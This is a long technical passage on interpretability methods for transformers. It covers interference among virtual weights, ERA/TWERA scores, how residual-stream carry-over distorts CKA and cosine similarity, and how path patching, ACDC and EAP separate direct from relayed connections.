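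Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one removes the weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. For a weight to the logit of token j, it equals

E[ log(1 − p(j)(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw × 1(j comes next) ],

where the last factor is 1 if j is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. For a positive weight, the logarithm is always negative, because the weight takes probability away from every other token. Only the second term can make up for this, and it applies only when j is correct. A positive weight towards a token that never follows its source is therefore always harmful, if only slightly.

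Turner and colleagues found a large weight with little effect while studying how the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the final "E" has to follow the token "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to the logits is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because the other paths through the model make "utions" very unlikely. When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" disappeared from the top of the list and "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often. This is unusually clean evidence of interference because the weight runs directly from one token to another, so a badly extracted feature can't explain it.

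Large weights are sometimes helpful. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights helpfully raise the logits of the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Another responds to the ends of words in European languages, particularly French, but its largest weights favour Arabic-script tokens, which is useless or harmful. Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occur at every size.

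High effectiveness is a better guide. In a sample of 1,111 weights across the six families, the most effective helpful weight in each family was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Among less effective weights, helpful and harmful ones are mixed. For the European-language feature, some of the most harmful weights remain among the helpful ones even after sorting by effectiveness. Effectiveness can't separate the two because, by design, it doesn't measure whether an effect is good or bad.

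### When two paths cancel

A large weight can also mislead when another path nearly cancels its contribution. One feature in the model is active on newlines in computer code, mostly in blocks of declarations. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, which suggests that it tracks a token's position. But position also reaches the feature through the attention heads, and the two contributions almost cancel. Across 271 stretches of text, each rise in one came with a nearly equal fall in the other (slope −0.993). Their sum supplied at most about 30% of the input the feature needs to become active.

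The feature gets its main signal from attention to earlier code tokens, such as "public". Newlines and other whitespace tokens receive similar amounts of this signal, but the other whitespace tokens have strong negative weights directly to the feature, which usually keep it inactive. The newline's weight is slightly positive and easy to overlook. Turner and colleagues found this explanation after sorting the weights by effectiveness, which brought the newline and whitespace weights to the top.

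Each position weight here correctly describes its own path, but it would be a mistake to interpret one path without the other. An experiment that cut only the direct path would leave the other path's effect unbalanced, and could make position look important to a feature that barely depends on it.

### How much remains after pruning

Turner and colleagues then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% of them raised the loss on held-out text by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. For comparison, the full model does 4.94 nats better than guessing uniformly among all tokens. Removing weights in order of size raised the loss far more. The model performed much worse when they kept only 1% of its virtual weights, which is roughly the number of parameters in the original transformer.

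The remaining weights are still too many to read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Weights with almost no effect would fall on either side of zero by chance, so this figure alone means little. But weights whose helpfulness was statistically distinguishable from zero still made up tens of percent of the total, which is tens of millions of weights in a model with 2.9 million parameters.

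A looser standard gives smaller numbers, because helpfulness is concentrated in a few weights. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights, about 8 million, account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and that 13.6% account for 99%. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect. Even 8 million is nearly three times the size of the original model, so interference is only part of the reason the model is hard to read. Turner and colleagues suspect that the larger problem is the choice of units, and that the weights might be far sparser if one grouped tokens by language or part of speech, for example.

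### Correcting for how often features are active together

Measuring helpfulness takes so much text that Turner and colleagues could only sample it, even in this tiny model. Typical weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so the average settles slowly. For an 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues had used a much cheaper correction, based on the idea that a weight between two features matters only if both are active on the same text. They call it expected residual attribution (ERA):

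ERA(i,j) = E[ a(i) × 1(a(j) > 0) ] × V(i,j).

The expectation is the average activation of the source i, counting only the tokens on which the target j is active. If the two features are never active together, the score is zero, however large the virtual weight. Weak activations often have no clear meaning, so Ameisen and colleagues also define a target-weighted form (TWERA), which gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

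TWERA(i,j) = ( E[ a(i) a(j) ] / E[ a(j) ] ) × V(i,j).

Ameisen and colleagues tried TWERA on a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of the feature's largest virtual weights led to features with no apparent relation to games. Ranking by TWERA removed many of these and kept sensible ones, including a feature for ultimate frisbee. This is encouraging, but they judged the improvement by eye, and the model may not use a connection that makes sense to a reader.

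Ameisen and colleagues also examined the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens. Even beyond the 99.9999th percentile, many positive weights joined features that were never active on the same token. They say this suggests interference but doesn't prove it, because the sample may have missed rare text that uses these connections.

TWERA can rank a tiny weight very highly if the two features it connects often occur together. For example, a weight of 0.05 with an average source activation of 2 scores 0.1, while a weight of 1 with an average of 0.01 scores only 0.01. If the features occur together because of something else in the text, the high score reflects the text more than the connection. *Circuit Insights* (2025) makes the related criticism that the scores depend on the dataset used to count joint activity, and so no longer come from the weights alone.

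TWERA also underestimates inhibitory connections. If a source feature reliably switches its target off, the two are rarely active together, so even a strong, real connection scores close to zero. The whitespace weights of the newline feature are an example. Turner and colleagues avoid the problem by recalculating the target's activation without the weight, which reveals targets that would have been active if the source had not suppressed them.

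Otherwise, the easily computed scores work fairly well. In the one-layer model, an adjusted version of expected attribution gave results similar to Fisher effectiveness, and Turner and colleagues doubt that refining such measures further would help much. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a more practical test of TWERA. Goel, Kauvar and Turner collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the model's answer when they suppressed it. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to be that one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given only examples of text that activated each feature. Also giving it the downstream features, ranked by TWERA, improved the score to 0.381. This is weak evidence because there were only ten groups, and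 it concerns lists of connections rather than any single connection.

### From one layer to many

The one-layer model has only one MLP, so it contains no weights from one feature to another. Its results don't directly measure the long-range edges between features that researchers draw in deeper models. The reason for interference still applies to those edges, because features in every layer write to the same narrow stream. But the proportions Turner and colleagues found, such as the 70% of weights that do almost nothing, may not hold in deeper models.

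Several of their simplifications also fail in deeper models. With normalisation, the effect of a virtual weight depends on everything else in the residual stream. A feature in the one-layer model has fixed effects on the logits, so its effectiveness is easy to calculate, but a feature in layer 3 of a deep model can act through many later heads and features. Deeper models also have more routes that might cancel one another. Even in the one-layer model, the results depend partly on the transcoder, which has several features with more than one meaning, and on the model itself, whose loss was still falling when training ended.

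The effectiveness of the weights from "IN" to the logits varies smoothly over about ten orders of magnitude, with no gap separating the weights that matter from the rest. Analysts therefore have to choose a cut-off, and two who chose differently would draw different circuits from the same model.

An alternative is to prevent the problem during training. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which almost all weights are zero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream. The circuits they found were simpler than those in ordinary models. However, Turner and colleagues cite a replication in which Drori found that such circuits can be small and easy to interpret yet unfaithful to the model's computation. Training a new model also doesn't show which connections in an existing one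 are interference.

An analyst can still use the loss-based test on a single proposed edge between distant layers. Olah and colleagues expect it to be practical for small numbers of weights in real models, where it could also show how far to trust scores that take less compute, such as TWERA. The analyst would have to remove only the product of what one feature writes and the other reads, then average the change in loss over enough text to include the rare cases in which the connection might matter.

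## How the residual stream makes distant layers look alike or dependent

Analysts also look for long-range connections in recorded activations. They run a model on many inputs, save the residual stream after each layer and compare the layers. The residual stream carries early outputs forward whether or not later layers use them. This alone can make layers 3 and 9 represent the inputs in similar ways, or make the same property decodable from both, so neither result shows that layer 9 uses information from layer 3.

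### Similarity from carry-over

Let h(i) be the stream after layer i, and let u be the total of everything the layers from i+1 to j add to it, so that h(j) = h(i) + u. Suppose u is perpendicular to h(i), which means the later layers neither strengthen nor cancel what was there. Then h(i) · h(j) is just the squared length of h(i), and the cosine between the two layers is

cos = ‖h(i)‖² / (‖h(i)‖ ‖h(j)‖) = ‖h(i)‖ / ‖h(j)‖.

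If the stream's squared norm grows fourfold between the two layers, its norm doubles and the cosine is 0.5. The derivation assumes nothing about what u depends on, so u could be random noise. An analyst who compared 0.5 with the chance level for unrelated directions in 768 dimensions, about 0.04, would take it as overwhelming evidence of a connection.

Real models come close to the perpendicular case. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes middle-layer updates that are nearly perpendicular to the stream. Later updates contribute less and point more along the stream, which raises the cosine similarity further.

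The same problem affects centred kernel alignment (CKA), the most common score for comparing layers. To calculate it, one makes a matrix for each layer with one row per input, subtracts the average from every column, and takes

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where the bars again denote the Frobenius norm. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the two layers treat the same inputs as similar to each other. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, worked out what carry-over alone does to it. If every layer adds an update of the same size and shape, uncorrelated with all the others, the CKA between layers i and j is exactly i/j. Layers 8 and 32 would score 0.25, and layers 31 and 32 would score 0.97, although no layer in this construction responds to any other.

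Gahtan and colleagues then compared trained models with this idealised case. They summarised the similarities between all pairs of layers as an "effective depth", roughly the number of distinct states the stream passes through. Uncorrelated updates give 2L/(L+1) for a model with L layers, which is always below 2. Fifteen of sixteen language models had an effective depth lower than this formula gives. OLMo-2-7B, which has 32 layers, had an effective depth of 1.15, compared with the 1.94 expected from carry-over alone. Networks with random weights scored in the same low range as trained ones, so the score mostly reflects the architecture.

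Allowing for the actual sizes of the updates did not close the remaining gap, but allowing for correlations between the updates more than accounted for it. Trained layers therefore resemble one another beyond what they inherit. This isn't evidence that one uses another's output, because two layers that receive nearly the same stream will tend to respond to the same inputs.

The basic control for carry-over is to compare the update each layer adds rather than the running sums. In the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B, the average CKA between neighbouring layers was 0.97 for the sums and 0.60 for the updates. In the 12-layer Pythia-160M, the values were 0.86 and 0.65. This control removes the inherited part, but it can miss real connections because a later head can read a signal and write something quite unlike it. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads write a signal about position and the name movers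 they connect to write names, so their outputs may not look alike.

Gahtan and colleagues also tried to weaken carry-over directly. They trained a 12-layer character-level model in which each block multiplied the incoming stream by a factor γ before adding its own output. With γ = 0.75, the model trained well and neighbouring layers remained about as similar as before (0.95 against 0.96). With γ = 0.25, the similarity fell to 0.52, but the model learned nothing beyond the frequencies of single characters. This modestly supports carry-over as the cause, since the layers became distinct only in networks that failed to train.

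A layer that adds an entirely new vector 30% as long as the residual stream leaves a cosine of 0.96 between its input and output, and the average update in the 40-layer OLMo-2-13B is about that large relative to the stream. High similarity between neighbouring layers is therefore weak evidence that the later one does little, though some researchers still read it that way. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026), for example, classifies certain layers as "idle" because the cosine between successive states exceeds 0.95. Removing layers is a better test. When Gahtan and colleagues skipped the two layers of Llama-3.1-8B whose inputs and outputs were most alike, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 4.6 to 5.8. It rose to 10.0 when they skipped four such layers and to 56.1 when they skipped eight.

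### Shared means and outsized activations

Two layers can also look alike for reasons unrelated to the input. Suppose one of the 768 coordinates equals 50 at every layer and on every prompt, while the others vary independently with a typical size of 1. The constant coordinate contributes 2,500 to the dot product of any two vectors, and each vector has a squared length of about 3,267. Their cosine is therefore about 0.77, even if they come from different layers and unrelated prompts.

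Centring, which subtracts each layer's average over the inputs, removes a constant like this one, and CKA includes this step. Centring doesn't help when the outsized coordinate varies with the input, because that variation then dominates the score. The usual remedy is to project out the few directions with the most variance (the top principal components) and compare what remains. This can also discard real signal, so it makes sense to report the score both with and without these directions.

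In language models, the most extreme activations often occur at a few tokens, especially the first. Gahtan and colleagues found that the residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B reaches about 310 times the size at the first position that it has elsewhere. In the models examined in *OrthoRank* (2025), the first token's state barely changes after these extreme activations form, so its cosine similarity between later layers is close to 1. For other tokens, similarity falls as the layers get further apart. An analyst who averages over all the tokens in a passage may therefore be measuring mainly the first one.

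These spikes can make layers look either more alike or more distinct. With ordinary averaging, Llama-3.1-8B's effective depth was 24% below the value for uncorrelated updates. Leaving out the first token increased the gap to 41%, so the spike had made the layers look more distinct. Gemma-3-12b, the only model above the reference value, fell below it whether Gahtan and colleagues dropped the first token, scaled all tokens to the same length or removed the top components. In OLMo-2-1B, by contrast, removing the top three components shrank the gap from 40% to 31%, which suggests that a few directions had inflated the similarity. Because the effect differs between models, subtracting a fixed amount from the score cannot correct for these activations.

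A more general check is to compare layer 3 on a set of inputs with layer 9 on the same inputs in a random order. Any similarity that remains can't come from the content of individual inputs. With plain cosines, this reveals a shared mean.

Shuffling shows that CKA has a bias that depends on sample size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), which compared different networks with each other, showed that unrelated representations score roughly d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of inputs. Gahtan and colleagues' own check was consistent with this, with a CKA of 0.093 for independent random states with 1,024 dimensions and 10,000 inputs. The expected score for data of this kind is close to d/(n + d), so with only 1,000 inputs it would have been about 0.5.

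Searching for the best-matching pair of layers adds another bias, as it does with pairs of heads, and a 64-layer model has 2,016 pairs to search. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by repeating the whole search on each shuffled dataset and comparing the real maximum with the shuffled maxima. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) objects that this correction can reverse the ranking of two models when the chance level differs between layer pairs. The paper favours a debiased form of CKA whose chance level is zero for every pair.

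However, a shuffle test can't show whether a high score comes from carry-over. Layers 3 and 9 contain some of the same vectors on the same input, and shuffling destroys that overlap along with any other relationship between the layers. According to a formula in *From Plato to Aristotle*, shuffled scores on 1,000 inputs have a standard deviation of about 0.0014 under debiased CKA. With equal updates, carry-over gives layers 3 and 9 a score of 0.33, which is more than 200 standard deviations above zero. Almost any two layers of the same transformer will therefore pass the test, whether or not the later layer uses anything from the earlier one.

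### Blocks in similarity maps

Researchers often display CKA scores as a map, with layers along both axes and brighter squares for more similar pairs. Maps of large networks tend to contain bright blocks, each covering a run of consecutive layers. Readers may infer from a block that its layers form a single functional unit, or that one representation passes through them intact.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced these blocks to a handful of inputs. Their work is now mainly of historical interest and concerns image classifiers, but the weakness it exposed belongs to the score and not to one kind of network. They start from a way of writing CKA in terms of principal components:

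CKA = Σ λ(i) λ′(j) ⟨u(i), u′(j)⟩² / ( √Σ λ(i)² √Σ λ′(j)² ).

Here λ(i) is the variance of one layer's i-th component, u(i) lists how strongly each input activates that component, and primes mark the other layer. The two layers' variances are multiplied together, so a component with 100 times the variance of another in both layers counts 10,000 times as much.

A few inputs with large activations can dominate CKA. Suppose that, in one layer, 990 of 1,000 inputs have activations of length 1 spread evenly over 500 directions, while the other 10 have activations of length 10 that all point the same way. The direction shared by those 10 then has about 500 times the variance of any other. If the same 10 inputs have the large activations in two such layers, the CKA between the layers exceeds 0.99, even if their activations for the other 990 inputs are unrelated.

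Nguyen and colleagues found this pattern in residual networks trained to classify small photographs. A few images had projections on the first principal component that were orders of magnitude larger than most, and these were the same images throughout a block. They tended to share a background colour, which was blue in one network and white in another that differed only in its random starting point. In the first network, a plain blue image activated the middle layers even more strongly than the blue-background photographs did.

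To test whether these images caused the blocks, Nguyen and colleagues kept the networks unchanged and redrew the maps without the 10% of images that had the largest projections. The blocks disappeared in all three networks they tried, and in one of them removing 1% of the images was enough. In an earlier paper, *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), the group had nearly eliminated the blocks by removing the first principal component. They also noted in that paper that every layer inside a block still computes a nonlinear transformation of its input.

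Blocks also appear in networks without residual connections, so carry-over can't be the only cause. Shuffling the inputs would not reveal that the images with the largest activations dominate the score. It breaks the pairing between those images in the two layers, which makes the original score look highly significant by comparison. The appropriate control is to recompute the map without those images.

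### Growing norms and normalisation

The residual stream's norm usually grows as layers add to it, and normalisation divides the stream by that norm before each component reads it. A vector that layer 3 writes keeps its length in the stream but makes up a shrinking share of what later components read. If the norm triples between layers 3 and 9, the vector reaches a head in layer 9 at a third of the strength it would have had just after layer 3. An analyst who multiplies layer 3's output by layer 9's input weights will therefore overestimate connections from early layers to late ones unless they also divide by the norm recorded at layer 9.

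Normalisation also makes a component depend on earlier components that write nothing in the direction it reads. Suppose the stream has only two coordinates, (3, 4), and a later component reads just the first after dividing by the vector's length. It receives 3/5 = 0.6. Removing an earlier component that contributed (0, 4) changes the stream to (3, 0), so the later component receives 3/3 = 1, an increase of two thirds.

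*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) points out that this happens between almost every component of a transformer and almost everything after it. Researchers usually deal with it by freezing the scale, so that when they remove or change a component, they reuse the value recorded in the normal run. In the example, the divisor would stay at 5 and the later component would still receive 0.6.

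Freezing the scale can hide a real mechanism, though. Some neurons in GPT-2 appear to regulate the model's confidence by changing the size of the stream. Baroni and colleagues removed normalisation from GPT-2 models by replacing it with a fixed scale, one layer at a time, and retraining briefly after each step. These neurons were inactive in the resulting models. Interventions are therefore best run both with and without the frozen scale. A dependence that disappears when the scale is frozen operates through the overall size of the stream, so drawing it as an arrow between two components would be inaccurate.

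### Carried along, recomputed or used

An analyst who has ruled out all these confounds may still be able to decode the same property from two distant layers. The residual stream might have carried the information forward from the earlier layer, or the layers in between might have computed it again. Either way, decoding the information doesn't show that the model uses it.

Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, tried to separate inheritance from recomputation in a 12-layer vision transformer trained only to classify images. At each layer, he fitted a linear probe, a simple model that predicts from the stream how far away each patch of the image is. The probe's weights define a direction in the stream. In 20 pairs of images with very different depths, he replaced the first image's value along that direction at one layer with the second's, leaving all other directions unchanged. He then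 measured how far the predictions of the probes at later layers shifted towards those for the second image.

| Layer patched | Effect one layer later | Two layers later | Four layers later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 5% | 2% |
| 5 | 54% | 32% | 17% |
| 8 | 76% | 40% | 18% |

Sanghavi reasons that the signal would have stayed near 100% if the residual stream had only carried it forward. He concludes that the model partly rebuilds its depth estimate at each layer from the rest of the representation, which still described the first image, and that the estimate is most stable in the middle layers.

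The decay could also arise because each layer has its own probe, and the probes need not point the same way. If the probes at layers 1 and 2 have quite different directions, the layer 2 probe will miss most of the patched signal even if the signal stays unchanged in the stream. Comparing the angles between the probes, or following the patched signal along its original direction, would help to decide between the two explanations. The experiment does show that decoding depth from layers 1 and 5 is no evidence that one signal runs from layer 1 to layer 5. Sanghavi also concedes that his tests don't show that the model uses depth to classify images.

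Similarity is also a poor guide to what the model uses. In *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), Peng, Rai and colleagues trained a 781-million-parameter language model with four parallel residual streams instead of one. The layers mix the streams, and in the middle of the model the streams form two groups, with high CKA similarity within each group. The researchers set two streams to zero at a given layer, then restored one and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions this repaired.

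With streams 1 and 3 set to zero, restoring stream 3 repaired 82% of the damage on average, and restoring stream 1 repaired 67%. For streams 0 and 2, the figures were closer, at 81% and 75%. A model can therefore depend on one stream more than another even when their representations are similar. The size of the difference is less reliable, because it comes from a single model with an unusual architecture, and the later layers would never normally receive a stream of zeros.

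In an ordinary transformer, the corresponding test is to skip a layer. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) supplements its CKA maps this way, removing one layer's update and running the rest of the model. Carry-over can still mislead, because every later running sum lacks the removed update whether or not any later layer used it. A difference between the sums is therefore not evidence that later layers depend on the skipped one. The analyst has to check whether the later layers' own updates change, and even then the skipped layer may have affected them indirectly, through the layers in between.

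### Direct logit attribution and erasure

The sum that makes layers resemble each other also gives analysts a convenient way of assigning credit for the output. Each logit is a dot product with the normalised final stream, so one can split it into one contribution per component, a technique called direct logit attribution. For the difference between the logits of two tokens A and B, the credit of a component that wrote the vector c is

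credit = (w(A) − w(B)) · c / σ,

where w(A) and w(B) are the output weights of the two tokens and σ is the scale recorded at the final normalisation. Apart from constant terms, the credits add up exactly to the logit difference. A large credit for a component in the first layer looks like a connection that spans the whole network.

The credits add up, but a component's credit doesn't necessarily measure its influence, because the formula freezes the scale and so ignores how removing the component would change σ. Baroni and colleagues compared the credits of GPT-2 small's attention heads with the effect of subtracting each head's output from the final stream. The two differed by an average of 49% of the size of the true effect, but agreed perfectly in the version of the model without normalisation. Dividing every head's credit by the same σ can't change the credits' ranking at a given token,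 so *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) regards normalisation as the mildest source of error. However, the heads' real effects can rank differently from their credits, because removing different heads changes σ by different amounts.

The method also misses components that act through others. A head in layer 3 that influences where a later head attends may get no credit. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) measured the resulting bias towards late layers. In the model it studied, the later half of the layers received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. But removing the 16 components with the most credit from the later half changed 32% of predictions, and doing the same in the earlier half changed 29%.

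Erasure leads to a more serious mistake. Suppose an early head writes a vector that happens to favour token A by 2 logits, and a later head erases 90% of it by writing −0.9 times the same vector. The early head gets credit for +2 logits and the later head for −1.8. The two heads appear to push the model's decision strongly in opposite directions, but together they contribute only 0.2 logits.

In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024) found a case of this in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model with a 512-dimensional stream. To follow a head's output b through the stream, they used the projection ratio, a · b / ‖b‖², which gives the share of b still present in a vector a. On 300 samples of text, the ratio for the third head in the first layer stayed near 1 until the end of the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of the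 third layer. Six of the eight heads in that layer consistently wrote in the direction opposite to the early head's output, and together they removed a median of 91% of it.

The six heads might have been writing in that direction independently of the early head. To check, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the early head's output from the six heads' value inputs, leaving it in the stream for everything else. If the six heads were responding to the early head, this should stop them from cancelling its output. The ratio after the third layer rose from 0.12 to 0.91, which is strong evidence of a real connection from the early head to the six later ones through value-composition.

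Next, they measured how erasure affects the credits. They isolated the erasing part of the six heads' output by taking the difference between the heads' normal output and their output in the modified run. Across 30 samples, they compared the credits that the early head and this erasing part received for the model's top two predictions at each position. The credits had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the erasing part cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution.

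Janiak and colleagues then designed prompts to make direct logit attribution give misleading results. They picked four tokens whose output weights line up with what the early head writes, and for each they wrote a prompt that makes it the natural next word. One prompt, about something in a cupboard, ends with "on the top or on the", and the model correctly prefers "bottom" to "top" by 1.07 logits. Direct logit attribution gives the early head substantial credit for this. But when Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its credit stayed the same for all four prompts, while the same test greatly changed the credits of the other highest-scoring heads. The early head was therefore not using the cupboard sentence to choose "bottom".

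This check alone would not rule out a constant push towards "bottom", because a head can favour a token regardless of the prompt. The erasure measurements indicate that later heads remove most of that push. Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model, with prompts chosen to mislead, so their results don't show how often the problem arises elsewhere. They also didn't identify how the components in between use the early head's output before the third layer removes it. An analyst who relied on the credits would have drawn a mostly artefactual edge from the first layer to the output, and missed the edge to the third layer that the intervention confirmed. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging credits over prompts with different correct answers, and patching activations to measure effects that the credits leave out.

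## Separating direct connections from relayed ones

Patching an activation shows whether a change in one component affects another. It doesn't show that the second component reads the first one's output directly, because the effect may have passed through other components in between.

### A chain of three components

Suppose components A, B and C run in that order and share a residual stream with two coordinates. A writes a number to the first coordinate. B reads that number, doubles it and writes the result to the second coordinate. C reads only the second coordinate and outputs three times its value. On the original prompt, A writes 1, so B writes 2 and C outputs 6. On an altered prompt, A writes 4, so B writes 8 and C outputs 24.

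If an analyst runs the original prompt but sets A's output to 4, C's output rises from 6 to 24. C depends on A but never reads the coordinate that A writes to. An arrow from A to C would be an artefact, because B relays the entire effect.

To do this in a real model, an analyst would use activation patching:

1. Run the altered prompt and record A's output.
2. Run the original prompt, replacing A's output with the recorded one and recomputing everything after A.
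3. Compare C's output, or the model's logits, with those of a normal run on the original prompt.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls this version noising, because it puts an altered activation into an otherwise normal run. Denoising puts an original activation into a run on the altered prompt. The two can give different results when a component's effect depends on activations in the rest of the model. For the IOI task, the altered prompt can contain three different names, so that the heads that detect repetition have no repeated name to detect.

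The term "indirect effect" can be confusing. In causal mediation analysis, it means the part of the prompt's effect on the output that passes through a chosen component. Activation patching is meant to measure this. Even a head that writes straight to the logits has an indirect effect by that definition, because it lies between the prompt and the output. A relayed effect, by contrast, runs from one component to another through a third.

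### Path patching

To patch only the path from one attention head, the sender, to another, the receiver, Wang and colleagues ran the model four times:

1. Run the original prompt and record every head's output.
2. Run the altered prompt and record the sender's output.
3. Run the original prompt again with every head frozen at its recorded output, except the sender, which gets its output from the altered prompt. Record the query, key or value that the receiver would now compute.
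4. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only the receiver's query, key or value with the recorded one. Recompute everything after the receiver and measure the logits.

To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, one treats the final residual stream as the receiver.

In the example, freezing B keeps the second coordinate at 2 when A's output changes to 4. C still outputs 6, so the false edge from A to C disappears. Path patching from A to B changes B's output to 8 and C's to 24, so both real edges in the chain remain.

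The result depends on which components one freezes. Wang and colleagues did not freeze the MLPs, so the false edge returns if B is an MLP. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) used the same procedure. The table gives C's output for the original chain and for a second network in which C also adds the first coordinate to its result.

| Intervention on the original prompt | C reads only B | C reads both A and B |
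|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 7 |
| Patch A, recompute everything after it | 24 | 28 |
| Patch the path from A to C, B frozen | 6 | 10 |
| Patch the path from A to C, B recomputed | 24 | 28 |

In the second network, A has a total effect of 21 on C, of which 3 is direct and 18 relayed. The two parts sum to the total because every step is linear. In a real model they usually don't, so subtracting the direct effect from the total gives only a rough measure of what other components relay.

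Freezing everything between the sender and the receiver has a simple interpretation in a residual stream. The receiver's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so path patching with all intermediate components frozen replaces one term of that sum:

new input to C = old input − A(original) + A(altered).

Freezing the other attention heads and the MLPs isolates the direct effect. Freezing only the heads tests just whether another attention head relays the signal, which may be the more useful question when explaining a behaviour.

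### Searching by hand

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends starting with coarse patches, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and token, then patching smaller components, and finally using path patching to see which components interact. Circuit researchers often work backwards from the output, finding the heads with the largest direct effects on the logits, then the heads that most affect those, and so on until they have explained the behaviour.

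Such searches do find long edges. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) used path patching to study how a model completes syllogisms, with altered prompts that changed the term linking the two premises. Head 11.10 depended strongly on heads 5.8, 6.1, 6.15 and 7.2, which are between four and six layers earlier. The paper identified these four as induction heads from their attention patterns, so there is some independent evidence about what they do. But attention patterns can't show whether an MLP in the intervening layers transforms the heads' signals on the way to 11.10.

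The outcome also depends on the metric. The logit difference between two candidate answers doesn't change if a head raises both logits equally or affects only other words. Averaging can also hide an edge. If patching it raises the logit difference by 3 on half the prompts and lowers it by 3 on the other half, the average effect is zero. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) points out that Wang and colleagues' measure of a whole circuit allows this kind of cancellation, because it compares averages. Measuring the effect on each prompt would reveal the cancellation.

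### Automating the search

Testing every edge by hand is impractical even in GPT-2 small. Conmy and colleagues automated the search in 2023 with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It starts with the full graph and works from the output back to the input. At each component it tries cutting the incoming edges one by one, which means giving the receiver the sender's output from the altered prompt. If H is the graph so far and e the edge being tested, ACDC removes e permanently when

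D(H without e) − D(H) < τ.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of the full model and the reduced graph, and τ is a threshold the analyst chooses. In the three-component chain, cutting the edge from A to C changes nothing, so ACDC would remove it.

ACDC's decision about each edge depends on which edges it has already removed, and it never revisits a decision. Suppose two edges carry the same information and the receiver needs only one of them. ACDC removes the first one it tests, because cutting it does no harm, and then keeps the second, which has become essential. Testing them in the opposite order would keep the other edge, although the model uses both in the same way. The method is also slow, since it may need a separate run for each of the 32,491 edges in the GPT-2 small graph, and each run has to cover the whole set of prompts.

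Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these runs with a linear estimate. For an edge from u to v,

EAP(u→v) = (a′(u) − a(u)) · ∂M/∂x(v).

Here a(u) and a′(u) are the sender's outputs on the original and altered prompts, M is the metric, and the gradient measures how M responds to a small change in the receiver's input x(v) on the original prompt. Scoring all the edges takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

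EAP separates direct effects from relayed ones because it takes the gradient at the receiver's own input. In the chain, let M be C's output. Changing the first coordinate at C's input does not change M, so the edge from A to C scores 3 × 0 = 0. The edge from A to B scores 3 × 6 = 18, and the edge from B to C scores 6 × 3 = 18. These scores are exact because the chain is linear.

### Where the linear estimate fails

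Attention is far from linear. Suppose a later head divides its attention between two positions, and the first position's score is 6 higher than the second's. The head gives the first position 99.8% of its attention. If patching an edge lowers the difference in scores by 8, to −2, attention to the first position falls to 11.9%, a drop of 87.8 percentage points. The linear estimate of this drop is only 2 points, because attention starts close to its maximum, where the gradient is about 0.25 points per unit. This error, called saturation, gives an edge that redirects most of the head's attention an estimated effect close to zero.

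A version with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces the error by averaging the gradient over m points between the two prompts:

EAP-IG(u→v) = (a′(u) − a(u)) · (1/m) Σ ∂M/∂x(v) at z′ + (k/m)(z − z′), for k = 1, …, m.

The vectors z and z′ are the embeddings of the original and altered prompts. If the difference in attention scores moves evenly from −2 to 6 along the line between them, five points give an estimated drop of 77.9 percentage points, much closer to the true 87.8. The method now needs about m forward and backward passes, still far fewer than one run per edge.

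Using more points still doesn't make the estimate exact. EAP-IG moves the whole prompt along the line, so every component changes at once, while patching a single edge leaves the rest of the model's input unchanged. The averaged gradient may therefore reflect states that patching a single edge would never produce.

Gradient-based scores can also be wrong when a component's effects cancel. Suppose a component is estimated to raise the metric by 2 through one route and lower it by 2 through another, so its score is zero. If the second route saturates and lowers the metric by only 0.5, the true effect is 1.5. Scoring edges separately prevents the cancellation only if the two routes leave the component through different edges. If they leave through the same edge and divide further downstream, that edge's score is still zero.

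### How far two current methods agree

These methods date from 2023 and 2024, but EAP-IG is still in use. Li and Subramani compared it with relevance patching (RelP), which needs only one backward pass and replaces the gradient with a signal designed to preserve the total attribution from one layer to the next. Li and Subramani scored heads, MLP blocks and individual MLP neurons on 1,000 examples of each task.

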